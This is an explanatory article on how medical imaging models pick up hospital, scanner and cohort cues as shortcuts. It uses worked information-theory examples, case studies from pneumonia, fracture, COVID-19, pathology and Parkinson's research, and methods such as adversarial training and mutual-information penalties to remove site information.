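# Site and study bias in medical imaging models, and mutual-information penalties against it

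## What is site bias, and what does mutual information measure?

Site bias is error in a medical imaging model's predictions caused by the model relying on where a scan came from instead of on signs of disease. It can arise whenever researchers train a model on scans pooled from several hospitals or research projects. Hospitals differ in how their scans look and in how many of their patients are ill, so recognising the hospital helps a model predict the diagnosis. This can cause errors for patients who don't fit that pattern. Mutual information, a quantity from information theory, measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another, so researchers can use it to quantify how much a model has learned about the hospital.

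### From scan to prediction

Most of the models discussed here are convolutional neural networks, which pass an image through many layers of small learned filters. Zhao, Adeli and Pohl (2020), in *Training confounder-free deep learning models for medical applications*, describe the standard design as two parts. A feature extractor reduces each scan to a list of numbers, called its features, and a classifier computes the prediction from that list alone. The pneumonia detector in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (2018), by Zech, Badgeley and colleagues, reduces a chest X-ray of 224 by 224 pixels, about 50,000 in all, to 15 features. Its last layer computes a weighted sum of those features and converts it into a probability between 0 and 1.

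Ordinary training (empirical risk minimisation) feeds the network scans with known diagnoses and adjusts both parts to reduce the average prediction error. Nobody specifies which features the network should compute, so it can learn any visible pattern that lowers this error, such as a shadow on the lung or a metal marker that one hospital places on its X-rays.

### Why the scans come from many places, and what "site" covers

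Training such a network often takes more scans than one hospital can gather. Yamashita, Yahata and colleagues (2019), in *Harmonization of resting-state functional MRI data across multiple imaging sites*, call it nearly impossible for a single site to collect brain scans from enough people. Their own project took five years and 14 scanners at eight Japanese institutes to reach 2,239 participants. Other pooled datasets combine whole studies. A study, or cohort, is a research project that recruited and scanned people under its own rules, and those rules can affect the data as much as the hospital and its scanners do. *Learning to Unlearn* (2018) treats study membership itself as the source of bias, based on evidence that models built on one study generalise poorly to others, even when both studies aimed to capture the same condition.

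*Site Is Decodable Before Pretraining* (Rahbar, 2026) uses "site" to cover the scanner, the scan settings and the people each centre recruited. Datasets tend to record site as a single code per scan, which combines several largely unrelated differences.

Some differences between sites are physical. MRI scanners differ in manufacturer, magnetic field strength and number of receiving channels, and staff choose different settings for resolution and timing. A shared protocol reduces these differences but does not eliminate them. Yamashita's group agreed on one, but three of the nine sites in their patient dataset did not use it.

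Other differences come from the patients. If one hospital sees mostly atypical depression and another mostly melancholic depression, their scans can differ even on identical machines. Yamashita and colleagues, who give this example, call the effect "sampling bias" and use "measurement bias" for the effects of equipment and settings. Hospitals also specialise in different disorders. In the patient dataset, all 49 people with autism came from one site, all 65 with obsessive-compulsive disorder came from another, and two sites contributed only healthy volunteers.

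Sites can also differ in how they label images. Castro, Walker and Glocker (2020), in *Causality matters in medical imaging*, point out that the centres in an international project may follow different grading scales, or rely on senior radiologists in one place and trainees in another. Zech and colleagues used three labelling methods in one project. Curators read the written reports for X-rays from Indiana University, and a rule-based text program labelled those from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). For X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York, the team trained a separate text program on hand-labelled reports. Labelling differences leave the image unchanged but affect which diagnosis goes with it, which is enough to tie the site to the label.

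Correcting for site bias is complicated because hospitals differ in both their scanners and their patients. The make of a scanner has no medical relevance, so a model loses nothing by ignoring it, but the mix of patients at a hospital is partly medical information.

### Two hospitals

Suppose that hospitals A and B each supply 1,000 scans for training. At A, 90% of the patients have the disease, compared with 10% at B.

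| | Diseased | Healthy |
|---|---|---|
| Hospital A | 900 | 100 |
| Hospital B | 100 | 900 |

The pool looks balanced, with 1,000 diseased patients and 1,000 healthy ones. But a model could ignore the anatomy and read only the hospital, answering "diseased" for every scan from A and "healthy" for every scan from B. It would be right on 900 of the 1,000 scans from each hospital, or 90%. On new patients with the pattern reversed, 10% ill at A and 90% ill at B, the same rule would be right on only 100 scans from each hospital, or 10%. A test set like this, which reverses the training link between confounder and label, is called an inverted test set. Müller and Berens (2026) use such a reversal to illustrate the problem in *Mitigating Shortcut Learning via Feature Disentanglement in Medical Imaging*. An inverted test set is best thought of as a stress test, because disease rates at real hospitals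 don't suddenly swap. In a milder case, with half the patients ill at each hospital, the rule would score 50%, the same as chance.

The hospital in this example is a confounder, a factor linked to both the image and the label in the training data. Age is a confounder in a brain-scan dataset that Zhao and colleagues used to detect HIV infection, because the patients were 51 years old on average, the healthy controls were 45, and brains change with age. Castro and colleagues use "confounder" only for a common cause of two variables. Müller and Berens note that the machine-learning literature uses the word more loosely, alongside "spurious correlation" and "Clever Hans behaviour", for much the same phenomenon.

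A shortcut is a cue that predicts the label in the training data but is not a sign of the disease, such as the general look of hospital A's scans. Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) give a toy example in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*. They trained a small network to tell stars from moons, using pictures in which the stars were always at the top right or bottom left and the moons were in the other two corners. The network did very well on new pictures of the same kind, but its accuracy fell to chance when the researchers moved the stars and moons around, because it had learned their positions instead of their shapes.

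The toy also explains why the usual check misses the problem. Developers commonly set aside a random part of their pooled data and test on that, but in the part they set aside the stars are still in their old corners. A random tenth of the scans from A and B would likewise give the hospital-only rule its 90%. Zech and colleagues had a real counterpart in their X-rays, where 34.2% of Mount Sinai's images and 1.2% of those from the NIH showed pneumonia: ranking patients by hospital alone reached an AUC of 0.861. (AUC is the probability that a model scores a random diseased case above a random healthy one, and 0.5 is chance.)

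Training can settle on the hospital even when the scans also show the disease. Suppose the scans contain a real sign of disease that gives the right answer for 80% of patients, at either hospital and whatever the diagnosis. For a patient from A, the hospital alone puts the odds of disease at 9 to 1. If the sign is absent, those odds fall by a factor of four, to 2.25 to 1, so "diseased" is still the better guess. The reverse holds at B. The most accurate classifier using both cues therefore gives the same yes-or-no answers as one that uses only the hospital. At A, the classifier with both cues estimates the probability of disease as 97% when the sign is present and 69% when it is absent, both above 50%.

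*A Primer on Causal and Statistical Dataset Biases* (Jones and Glocker, 2025) distinguishes the errors of imperfect models from dataset bias, which even a "perfect" model with no error on its training data would reproduce. Neither another 10,000 scans from A and B nor a bigger network would help with dataset bias.

*Adaptation of Foundation Models in Medical Image Analysis* (2026), a review of 705 studies, distinguishes between the presence of a cue in a model's features and the model's reliance on it. Researchers test for presence with a probe, a simple classifier trained to predict the site from frozen features. A successful probe does not prove that the diagnosis depends on the site. To test that, researchers have to change the cue, or break its link with the label, and see whether the predictions change. Vásquez-Venegas, Wu and colleagues, in *Detecting and Mitigating the Clever Hans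 Effect in Medical Imaging*, reviewed 173 papers published between 2010 and 2024 and concluded that most machine-learning studies in the field neither report nor test for shortcut learning.

### Entropy and mutual information

To say how much the features give away about the hospital, one first needs a measure of uncertainty. The entropy of a variable X, in bits, is

H(X) = Σ p(x) log₂ (1/p(x)),

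where the sum runs over the values that X can take and p(x) is the probability of each. A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit. A coin that lands heads nine times in ten has 0.9 × 0.152 + 0.1 × 3.322 = 0.469 bits, since anyone who guesses heads will usually be right, and a two-headed coin has none. The conditional entropy H(X|Y) is the uncertainty about X that remains, on average, for someone who knows Y. Mutual information is the difference between the two:

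I(X;Y) = H(X) − H(X|Y).

In the two-hospital example, Y is the diagnosis and S is the site. Half of the pooled patients are ill, so H(Y) = 1 bit. Nine in ten patients at A are ill and nine in ten at B are healthy, so once the hospital is known, the remaining uncertainty is that of a 90/10 split, H(Y|S) = 0.469 bits. The mutual information between diagnosis and hospital is therefore 1 − 0.469 = 0.531 bits, which means that knowing the hospital removes a little over half of the uncertainty about the diagnosis, even without the scan.

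Mutual information is symmetric, as the *Lecture Notes on Algorithmic Information Theory* (2025) show from the definition, so the diagnosis also removes 0.531 bits of doubt about the hospital. It is never negative, and it is zero only if the two variables are independent. A second formula for the same quantity makes the link with independence plain:

I(X;Y) = Σ p(x,y) log₂ [ p(x,y) / (p(x) p(y)) ].

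The fraction is how often two values occur together, divided by how often they would if hospital and diagnosis were unrelated. Diseased patients from hospital A make up 45% of the pool, but would make up 25% if the two were unrelated. Adding the terms for all four combinations of hospital and diagnosis gives 0.531 again.

Mutual information measures how strongly hospital and diagnosis are linked, but not which diagnosis goes with which hospital. The inverted test set also has 0.531 bits, because the hospital predicts the diagnosis equally well there, with the link reversed. A high value means that a shortcut is available. Whether the shortcut helps or hurts with new patients depends on whether each hospital is linked to the same diagnosis as in the training data.

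The quantity that matters most for site bias is the one between the site S and the features, written Z:

I(Z;S) = H(S) − H(S|Z).

The mutual information between the features and the hospital is the uncertainty about the hospital before seeing the features, minus the uncertainty that remains after seeing them. The first term depends only on the dataset, and is 1 bit for two hospitals of equal size. If the features identify the hospital with certainty, the second term is zero and the mutual information in this example is the full 1 bit. If the features don't help in guessing the hospital, the two terms are equal and the mutual information is zero.

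In *Scanner invariant representations for diffusion MRI harmonization*, Moyer, Ver Steeg and colleagues (2020) wanted a representation of each scan that was independent of the scanner. Independence is an all-or-nothing condition and hard to impose on a network directly, so they replaced it with mutual information, which training can push towards zero. No processing of the features Z can add information about the site S. If I(Z;S) is zero, a classifier that works from the features alone therefore cannot recover the hospital or use it in its predictions, however complex the classifier is.

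Diagnosis and hospital overlap in the example, however, and features that carry the one will carry some of the other. Conditional mutual information takes the overlap out:

I(Z;S|Y) = H(S|Y) − H(S|Z,Y).

Conditional mutual information measures how much information the features give about the hospital beyond what the diagnosis already gives. The three hypothetical kinds of features below show how much it can differ from ordinary mutual information. The figures are in bits and use the same pool of 2,000 scans.

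| What the features contain | Information about the diagnosis, I(Z;Y) | Information about the hospital, I(Z;S) | Information about the hospital, given the diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the hospital's identity | 0.531 | 1 | 0.469 |
| Only the sign that is right for 80% of patients | 0.278 | 0.173 | 0 |
| Only the true diagnosis | 1 | 0.531 | 0 |

In the first column, the hospital's name carries nearly twice as much information about the diagnosis as the real sign does, which is why a model can learn the shortcut. In the last row, a perfect detector that ignores the hospital still has features with 0.531 bits of information about it, only because a sick patient in this pool probably came from A. Among patients with the same diagnosis, its features carry no information about the hospital.

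*Learning Not to Learn* (2018) adds the mutual information between the features and the unwanted variable to the loss, which training minimises. When the unwanted variable is the site, the added term is a site penalty, so features that identify the hospital raise the loss, just as wrong diagnoses do.

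## How do scanners, protocols and study cohorts enter a model's predictions?

Site affects a model's predictions when two conditions hold. The image must reveal where it came from, and the place must help to predict the label in the training data. A formula that Jones and Glocker apply to groups of patients shows how the two combine, and it works for sites as well. For an image x, a diagnosis y and a site s,

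p(y|x) = Σ p(y|x,s) p(s|x),

where the sum runs over the sites in the training data. The left side is the probability of disease given the image, which is what ordinary training teaches a network to estimate. On the right, p(s|x) is how strongly the image points to each site, and p(y|x,s) is the probability of disease for a patient with that image at that site.

When the image identifies the site, p(s|x) is close to 1 for that site and close to 0 for the others. The network then predicts best by applying that site's rule, which reflects its disease rate and labelling habits. If the rule is the same at every site, p(s|x) doesn't affect the prediction, so recognising the hospital doesn't help the network.

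### What the equipment leaves in the image

Some traces of the hospital are easy to see in an X-ray, such as the metal token that technicians place in the corner to mark left or right, which differs between hospitals. Zech and colleagues trained a network to identify the hospital an X-ray came from. The tokens strongly influenced the network, but it could identify the hospital without them. In a sample of 100 X-rays from the NIH, each divided into 49 regions, an average of 36 regions were each enough to identify the source with at least 95% certainty. The team suspected that the network was detecting subtle differences in scan settings, image processing and lossy file compression.

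Such traces can also distinguish departments within one hospital. Mount Sinai's inpatient wards used portable Konica Minolta scanners, while its emergency department used Fujifilm machines. The hospital's archive stored the Fujifilm images with the colours inverted, so air looked white. A network identified the correct department for all 6,254 test X-rays. The researchers noticed the inverted colours only afterwards, when they checked the images by hand.

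Patient positioning also affects the images. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, compared average images from four collections of chest X-rays and found consistent differences at the image borders. They attributed these to how patients stood, image processing, or whether the beam passed through the chest from the front or the back.

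In MRI, the software that reconstructs an image from the raw signal adds to the differences between scanners. *Identifying biases in a multicenter MRI database for Parkinson's disease classification*, by Souza, Winder and colleagues, cites earlier work linking scanner and protocol differences to image noise and contrast, and to measures of anatomy such as brain volume and cortical thickness. Some brain diseases change those same measures, so a scanner effect can look like a disease effect.

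Pathologists diagnose most cancers from thin slices of tissue stained with two dyes, hematoxylin and eosin. Howard, Dolezal and colleagues (2021), in *The impact of site-specific digital histology signatures on deep learning model accuracy*, describe how the preparation and scanning of these slides can differ between hospitals. Freezing tissue and fixing it in formalin produce different artefacts. The stain recipe and staining time affect the colour, and scanners differ in calibration, resolution and magnification. Common standards could in principle remove these differences, but Asilian Bidgoli, Rahnamayan and colleagues (2022), in *Bias reduction in representation of histopathology images using deep feature selection*, do not expect anyone to enforce them in the foreseeable future.

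### Who gets scanned, and who writes the label

These marks matter because sites differ in the kinds of patient they scan and in how they label them. Most of Mount Sinai's X-rays were portable scans of inpatients too unstable to travel to the radiology department, while all of Indiana's came from outpatients, so the look of a portable scan indicates a sicker patient. Even among portable scans at Mount Sinai, 41.1% of those from inpatient wards showed pneumonia, compared with 32.8% of those from the emergency department.

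Research cohorts can also recruit narrowly. Singhal, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Geographic and demographic gaps in publicly available Alzheimer's disease datasets*, found 24 publicly available datasets, nine of which had more than 80% White participants. They also cite a review of 255 studies that applied AI to brain scans. About 71% of those studies used a single cohort, the Alzheimer's Disease Neuroimaging Initiative. A model trained on this cohort and a smaller one can learn the recruitment rules of each.

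Hospitals also differ in how their X-rays are labelled. The text program that labelled Mount Sinai's X-rays counted pneumonia as present even when a radiologist had raised it only as a possibility, a more liberal rule than those used for the NIH or Indiana X-rays. Part of the large gap in pneumonia rates between Mount Sinai and the NIH may therefore come from differences in labelling rather than in disease.

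### Prevalence, presentation and annotation

Jones, Castro and colleagues (2023), in *No Fair Lunch*, sort these differences by cause. They treat an image as having two parts: X_Z, the visible signs of the disease, and X_A, the visible signs of the group a patient belongs to. A dataset is free of bias, by their definition, if the group signs add nothing to the prediction of the label once the disease signs are known:

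P(Y | X_Z, X_A) = P(Y | X_Z).

Their groups are mostly demographic, such as sex or race, but they note that a group can also be defined by location, and that traces of scanner settings then count as signs of group membership. When the groups are sites, the condition can fail in three ways.

A **prevalence** difference means the disease is more common at one site than at another. Hospitals A and B in the earlier example differ in this way, and so do Mount Sinai, which has many inpatients, and Indiana, which has outpatients.

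A **presentation** difference means that the same disease looks different from site to site. Jones and colleagues give the example of doctors in one region referring patients for ultrasound earlier in the course of a disease than doctors in another. A faint abnormality may then indicate disease in the region with early referral but mean very little in the other, so recognising the region helps a network interpret the image. This can happen even if the disease is equally common in both regions.

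An **annotation** difference means that sites would label the same patient differently. Jones and colleagues imagine a language model that labels chest X-rays from the written reports and makes more mistakes with Spanish reports because most of its training text was English. An image classifier trained on those labels can use traces of the scanner in an image to recognise where it was taken, and reproduce the labelling mistakes from that location.

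An experiment by Jones and Glocker suggests that the harm in this last case depends on how easily a model can identify the group from the image. They took 11 combinations of a medical image dataset and a patient trait (sex, age, race or skin type) and relabelled a quarter of the ill patients in one group as healthy. Where a classifier could not easily tell the groups apart (an AUC below 0.9), disease models trained on the bad labels lost no significant accuracy on clean data. Where the groups were easier to tell apart, the mislabelled group lost more accuracy. Hospitals are usually very easy to tell apart. The network that identified the source of an X-ray was right on more than 99.9% of those from the NIH and Mount Sinai.

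The three patterns need different treatment, but researchers cannot tell from a dataset alone which one produced it. Jones and colleagues suggest resampling or similar methods for unjustified prevalence differences and consistent relabelling for annotation differences. For unjustified presentation differences, they doubt that anything except better data will work in general. The gap in pneumonia rates between Mount Sinai and the NIH probably comes from differences in both prevalence and annotation, and the X-rays do not show how much each contributes.

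### Pneumonia: changing only the link

To see what a prevalence difference does by itself, Zech and colleagues built five training sets, each with 10,000 patients from the NIH and 10,000 from Mount Sinai. In every set, 5% of all patients had pneumonia, and the sets differed only in how those cases were split between the two hospitals. The table gives each model's AUC on new X-rays from the two training hospitals and on X-rays from Indiana, which supplied no training data. The hospital-only column gives the AUC from ranking patients by hospital alone, calculated from the disease rates.

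| Pneumonia rate, NIH / Mount Sinai | Hospital-only rule | Model, same two hospitals | Model, Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9% / 0.1% | 0.76 | 0.849 | 0.683 |
| 9% / 1% | 0.71 | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 5% / 5% | 0.50 | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% / 9% | 0.71 | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 0.1% / 9.9% | 0.76 | 0.899 | 0.641 |

The tokens, compression and scanners were present in all five training sets. When pneumonia rates were equal across the training hospitals, the model did about as well in Indiana as at those hospitals. As the rates moved apart, in either direction, its score rose at the training hospitals and fell in Indiana. However, Indiana had only 39 cases of pneumonia, so its scores are imprecise, and the confidence intervals for its scores of 0.732 and 0.641 overlap. The evidence for a gap between the training hospitals and Indiana is much stronger than the evidence for a decline in Indiana.

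In the natural data, where the gap in rates was much larger, a model trained on both Mount Sinai and NIH data reached an AUC of 0.931 on the pooled test set but 0.815 in Indiana. Within each hospital, its AUC was only 0.805 at Mount Sinai and 0.733 at the NIH. The pooled figure was higher largely because the model ranked Mount Sinai's patients above the NIH's. The model still did better in Indiana than models trained on one hospital alone (0.756 for Mount Sinai and 0.725 for the NIH), but its pooled test score overstated how well it would do there.

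### Hip fractures: the hospital's routine as a cue

Badgeley, Zech and colleagues (2019), in *Deep learning predicts hip fracture using confounding patient and healthcare variables*, studied cues from hospital routine in 23,602 hip X-rays from 9,024 patients. About 3% of the X-rays showed a fracture. A network pretrained on everyday photographs turned each X-ray into 2,048 features, and the team trained simple classifiers on those features. The classifiers predicted fracture with an AUC of 0.78, the scanner model with an AUC of 1.00, and whether the doctor had marked the order as a priority with an AUC of 0.79.

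The researchers then tested the fracture classifier on smaller sets of about 400 X-rays, half of them with fractures, choosing healthy cases that resembled the fracture cases more and more closely. Matching on age and sex left the AUC almost unchanged at 0.76. Adding other patient traits, such as body weight, pain and recent falls, reduced it to 0.67. When the team also matched on hospital variables such as scanner and department, the AUC fell to 0.52, no better than chance. Nearly all of the classifier's apparent skill had come from who the patients were and how the hospital had handled them.

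Another fracture detector, by Gale and others, performed equally well when Badgeley and colleagues repeated the matching test on it. It scored 0.99 on both the random and the matched test sets, although the researchers had fewer variables to match on. In the formula at the start of this section, a clearly visible fracture puts p(y|x,s) near 1 at every site, so knowing the site adds little. A model is most vulnerable to site bias when it detects the disease itself poorly, as the classifier built on photographs did.

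Badgeley and colleagues also pointed out that a radiologist who knows a patient has just had a fall may count the same evidence twice when consulting a model that has already picked up image features associated with recent falls. They simulated this by comparing two ways of combining the image with patient and hospital data. A single model given all the information reached an AUC of 0.91, while a rule that treated the image model's output as independent evidence reached 0.90, a small but statistically significant loss.

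### COVID-19: a perfect link

In the first year of the pandemic, many research groups trained COVID-19 detectors on datasets in which all the positive X-rays came from one source and all the negative ones from another. The source of an X-ray in such a dataset fully determines the diagnosis, so the mutual information between the two is as high as it can be. DeGrave and colleagues rebuilt a typical dataset of this kind. It had 408 positive images from a public collection, gathered largely from figures in scientific papers, and 112,120 negative images from the NIH. Models trained on it lost half of their predictive performance when tested on X-rays from hospitals around Valencia, Spain.

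To check other explanations, the team tried simpler networks and a test that counted a Spanish X-ray as positive only if a radiologist had noted signs of COVID-19 in it. Both showed the same gap. The team then swapped the text markers between one positive and one negative X-ray, which divided the predicted odds of COVID-19 by about 280 for the positive image and multiplied them by about a million for the negative one. Moving the shoulders of a negative X-ray up to the top corners, where they tended to sit in the positive images, raised its odds about 700-fold. Each change was significantly larger than the change from moving random patches of the same size. These are single examples, but they show that the models used the markers and body position to make their predictions.

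The researchers also trained models on the Spanish data, where positive and negative images came from the same part of the country but from different collections. These models also did well on images from their own sources and badly on images from elsewhere. In Physics World's *Machine-learning models that detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays are not suitable*, DeGrave and Janizek recommend that every institution in a study collect both positive and negative cases. If all the ill patients come from one source and all the healthy ones from another, a correction that removes all information about the source from a model's features also removes all information about the disease.

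### Cancer slides: hospitals in a public archive

The Cancer Genome Atlas (TCGA), a public archive of more than 20,000 digital slides from many hospitals, has supplied much of the training data for AI in cancer pathology. Howard and colleagues examined slides from more than 3,000 of its patients with six types of cancer. A network could identify the hospital that had submitted a slide with an average AUC between 0.964 and 0.998, depending on the cancer. A second network, given only clinical facts such as age, ancestry and tumour stage, averaged 0.623 on the same task. Patient mix therefore seems to explain little of the difference between hospitals' slides, and most of it probably comes from how the slides were prepared and scanned.

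To measure how much this signature inflated reported results, the team compared two versions of cross-validation, in which researchers split the data into parts, train on all but one and test on the part left out. In the usual version, slides from the same hospital end up in both the training and the test data. The version that Howard and colleagues proposed keeps all of a hospital's slides in one part, so a model is never tested on a hospital it was trained on.

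One study trained models to predict 58 characteristics from pathology slides, including mutations, survival and tumour type. It compared the usual split of slides between training and test data with one that kept each hospital's slides together. Keeping hospitals together lowered the AUC by 0.069 on average, and 20 of the 56 characteristics that were predictable with the usual split no longer were. The AUC for predicting ancestry in breast cancer fell from 0.798 to 0.507, about chance. Results hardly changed for characteristics that pathologists can see, such as the grade of some tumours.

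The University of Chicago was the only hospital whose breast cancer slides came mostly from patients of African ancestry. Models trained on Chicago slides more often misclassified its European-ancestry patients as having African ancestry, which suggests that they had learned the look of the hospital's slides. The sample had only 20 patients, three of them of European ancestry. Howard and colleagues also warn that their stricter test can hide a real biological association if it occurs at only one site.

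### Brain scans: a Parkinson's classifier that also encodes the centre

Souza and colleagues trained a network to detect Parkinson's disease on 1,880 MRI scans from 41 centres, 867 from patients and 1,013 from healthy people. It was right on 74% of the test scans. Probes on its frozen features identified the scanner model, out of 19, in 79% of cases and the centre, out of 41, in 71%, although the network had received neither label. They also identified the person's sex in 75% of cases, but 65% of the people in the test set were men, so guessing "male" every time would have been right for 65% of them.

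In this dataset, the rate of Parkinson's disease differed between centres and between scanners but not significantly between the sexes, so sex was of little use as a shortcut. Souza and colleagues used a mediation analysis, a regression that splits the association between two variables into a part that runs through a third variable and a direct part. About half of the association between the true and the predicted diagnosis ran through the centre, as read from the features. The share that ran through the scanner was smaller, with the direct part nearly three times as large. The analysis used existing predictions and did not alter any scans, so it supports but does not prove that the model relied on the centre.

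In a companion study, *Image-encoded biological and non-biological variables may be used as shortcuts*, Souza, Wilms and colleagues (2023) examined where in the scans this information sits. Networks they trained on the same 1,880 scans to name the centre directly were right 85% of the time. Adjusting the brightness of every scan to match a reference image, a simple form of harmonisation, left accuracy at 85%. The team then discarded brightness and kept only deformation maps, which record how much each part of a brain must grow or shrink to fit a standard template. Accuracy fell to 54%, still far above chance. When they shuffled the scans into ten artificial centres as a control, accuracy dropped to about 10%, the level expected from guessing.

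The 54% probably reflects differences between patients as well as technical ones. The deformation networks relied on areas that change with age, such as the fluid-filled ventricles, and the patients' ages and diagnoses contributed significantly to their accuracy. Centres that recruit older or sicker people scan differently shaped brains. Areas that change with age are also hard to align with a template, so alignment errors may explain part of the result.

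### Foundation models

Many developers now start from a foundation model, a large network pre-trained on huge numbers of images and reused for many tasks. If its features reveal which hospital an image came from, that information can pass into every tool built on it. *Biased data, biased AI* made an early comparison of two networks of the same design, using 8,579 TCGA slides from more than 140 institutions. Features from the network trained on non-medical images identified the institution with 70% accuracy, and features from the one trained to recognise cancer types did so with more than 86%. One possible reason for the difference is that hospitals contributed different cancers, so recognising the hospital helped the network predict the cancer type. Another is that training on slides makes any network more sensitive to their details.

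Newer and larger pathology models have the same weakness. *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences* (2025) evaluated ten publicly available models and found that their features predicted the medical centre more accurately than the type of tissue or cancer. When classifiers built on these features mistook one cancer for another, the errors were attributable to images of other cancers from the same centre.

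The same paper introduced a robustness index, which measures how far biology, instead of the centre, explains which images lie closest together in a model's feature space. *Robustifying pathology foundation models via fine-tuning* (2026) applied the index to ten foundation models on a benchmark of 28 biological classes from 34 medical centres. In November 2026, *Contrastive fine-tuning against stain and scanner bias improves robustness and downstream performance* (2026) proposed using matched images to correct such models after pre-training.

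*Medical foundation models converge less under label supervision* (2026) trained a probe on foundation-model features of chest X-rays. The probe identified which of 15 manufacturers made the scanner with 85.7% accuracy, compared with 31.9% for always guessing the most common one. It identified which of 37 institutions the X-ray came from with 46.6% accuracy, compared with 20.3% for always guessing the most common one. The study also measured how well pairs of models agreed with each other on the same X-rays, but no pair agreed significantly more or less within one manufacturer than across manufacturers.

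## How is a penalty on site information built into training?

Moyer, Gao and colleagues (2018), in *Invariant Representations without Adversarial Training*, multiply the penalty on an unwanted variable by a weight. For a site penalty, the loss becomes

loss = prediction error + λ × I(Z;S),

where Z is the features, S is the site and λ (lambda) is a number that the developer chooses. Setting λ to zero gives ordinary training. The larger λ is, the more diagnostic accuracy training gives up to make the features less informative about the hospital.

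The example of hospitals A and B shows the trade-off. Suppose the prediction error is the cross-entropy, the average of log₂(1/p), where p is the probability the model gave to the correct answer. A model that always answers 50/50 has an error of 1 bit per patient, and one that is always certain and right has an error of 0. The table compares three possible sets of features.

| What the features contain | Prediction error | I(Z;S) | Loss at λ = 0 | Loss at λ = 1 | Loss at λ = 2 |
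|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The sign of disease and the hospital | 0.364 | 1 | **0.364** | 1.364 | 2.364 |
| The sign of disease only | 0.722 | 0.173 | 0.722 | **0.895** | 1.068 |
| Nothing | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | **1** |

Ordinary training prefers the features that include the hospital. Once λ exceeds about 0.43, the sign of disease on its own gives a lower loss. Above about 1.6, the lowest loss comes from features that contain nothing at all, because even the real sign carries 0.173 bits about the hospital. (A conditional penalty, which compares only patients with the same diagnosis, would not charge for those 0.173 bits.)

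### Why training needs a bound

The mutual information in this example is easy to calculate because the features take only a few values. Real features are continuous, and the pneumonia detector of Zech and colleagues has 15 of them, so an exact calculation needs their full joint distribution at each hospital. Counting scans does not give a reliable estimate either. If each feature is divided into ten ranges, there are 10¹⁵ possible combinations, so in a pool of 2,000 scans nearly every scan would probably have its own combination. Each combination would then appear to identify its hospital, and the estimated mutual information would be near 1 bit even if the features held no information about the site.

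The distribution also changes every time training adjusts the network. Training requires calculating which small change to the features would reduce the penalty, and this can't be done from a table of counts.

Developers therefore replace I(Z;S) with a bound that a network can calculate. Adversarial training, the more common method, uses a lower bound, while Moyer's group proposed an upper bound.

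### The lower bound: a site classifier

Suppose that a second network, the site classifier, takes the features and gives a probability r(s|z) for each site. Its cross-entropy is the average of log₂(1/r) for the site that each scan really came from. No classifier can bring this below H(S|Z), the uncertainty about the site that the features leave. The exact relationship is

cross-entropy = H(S|Z) + average KL[p(s|z) ‖ r(s|z)].

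The last term is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far the classifier's probabilities are from the true ones. It is never negative, and it is zero only if the two match. Since I(Z;S) = H(S) − H(S|Z), it follows that

I(Z;S) ≥ H(S) − cross-entropy.

For two hospitals of equal size, H(S) is 1 bit. If a classifier always gives the correct hospital a probability of 90%, its cross-entropy is 0.152 bits, so the features must hold at least 0.848 bits about the hospital. If a classifier always answers 50/50, its cross-entropy is 1 bit and the lower bound is zero. That is true of any features whatever, so it rules nothing out. (MINE, a neural estimator of mutual information that Müller and Berens tested, also gives a lower bound.)

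Putting this bound into the loss in place of I(Z;S) gives the prediction error plus λ × (H(S) − cross-entropy). The dataset alone fixes H(S), so it makes no difference to training. What remains is

prediction error − λ × site classifier's cross-entropy.

Training adjusts the feature extractor to minimise this whole expression, which pushes the site classifier's error up. At the same time, it adjusts the site classifier to bring that error down. The method is called adversarial training because these two goals conflict, and the site classifier is often called the adversary.

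Ganin, Ustinova and colleagues (2015) reached the same objective in *Domain-Adversarial Training of Neural Networks* while trying to build a model that worked on two sources of data, only one of which was labelled. An existing theorem limits the error on the unlabelled source to a sum of terms that include the error on the labelled source and a measure of how well a classifier can tell the two sources apart. Adversarial training reduces the second of these. Another term is the error of the best single rule for both sources, which training cannot change. That term stays large if two hospitals label the same X-ray differently, however similar their features become.

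### One training step

Training with an adversary goes through the data in small batches. For each batch:

1. The feature extractor turns every scan into a list of features.
2. The diagnosis layer computes a probability of disease from the features, and the site classifier computes a probability for each hospital from the same features.
3. Backpropagation, the standard algorithm for training networks, works backwards from the two errors to find how a small change in each weight would affect them. These rates of change are called gradients.
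4. The diagnosis layer's weights move in the direction that lowers the diagnosis error, and the site classifier's weights move in the direction that lowers the site error.
5. The feature extractor's weights move in the direction that lowers the diagnosis error and raises the site error.

In symbols, the feature extractor's weights θ change according to

θ ← θ − μ (∂L_diagnosis/∂θ − λ ∂L_site/∂θ),

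where each L is one of the errors and μ sets the size of the step. The minus sign before λ is the only departure from ordinary training. With a plus sign, the network would learn features that make the hospital easier to identify.

Standard software only minimises the training loss, so *Unsupervised Domain Adaptation by Backpropagation* (Ganin and Lempitsky, 2014) introduced a gradient reversal layer between the feature extractor and the site classifier. The layer passes the features forward unchanged and multiplies the gradient by −λ on the way back. The 2015 version multiplies the gradient by −1 instead and applies λ to the whole site error. With plain gradient steps, a small λ then slows the site classifier's learning as well as reducing its influence on the features.

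A weakness of gradient reversal is that it rewards any increase in the site classifier's error, even one that comes from confident wrong answers. For a scan from hospital A, the classifier's loss is 1 bit if it gives A a probability of 50%, and 3.322 bits if it gives A only 10%. But a classifier that is reliably wrong can still tell the sites apart. Dinsdale, Jenkinson and Namburete (2021), in *Deep learning-based unlearning of dataset bias for MRI harmonisation and confound removal*, ran into this problem when they tried gradient reversal on brain scans from two datasets. Training got stuck at a point where the site classifier was right only 7.2% of the time, so reversing its answers would have identified the site 92.8% of the time.

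Their own method replaces the reversed gradient with a confusion loss. For N scanners, the confusion loss of a scan is

−(1/N) Σ log p_k,

where p_k is the probability that the site classifier gives to scanner k. It is lowest when every probability equals 1/N. With two hospitals it is 1 bit for a 50/50 answer and 1.737 bits for a 90/10 answer, whichever hospital gets the 90%. Features that produce confident mistakes therefore gain nothing.

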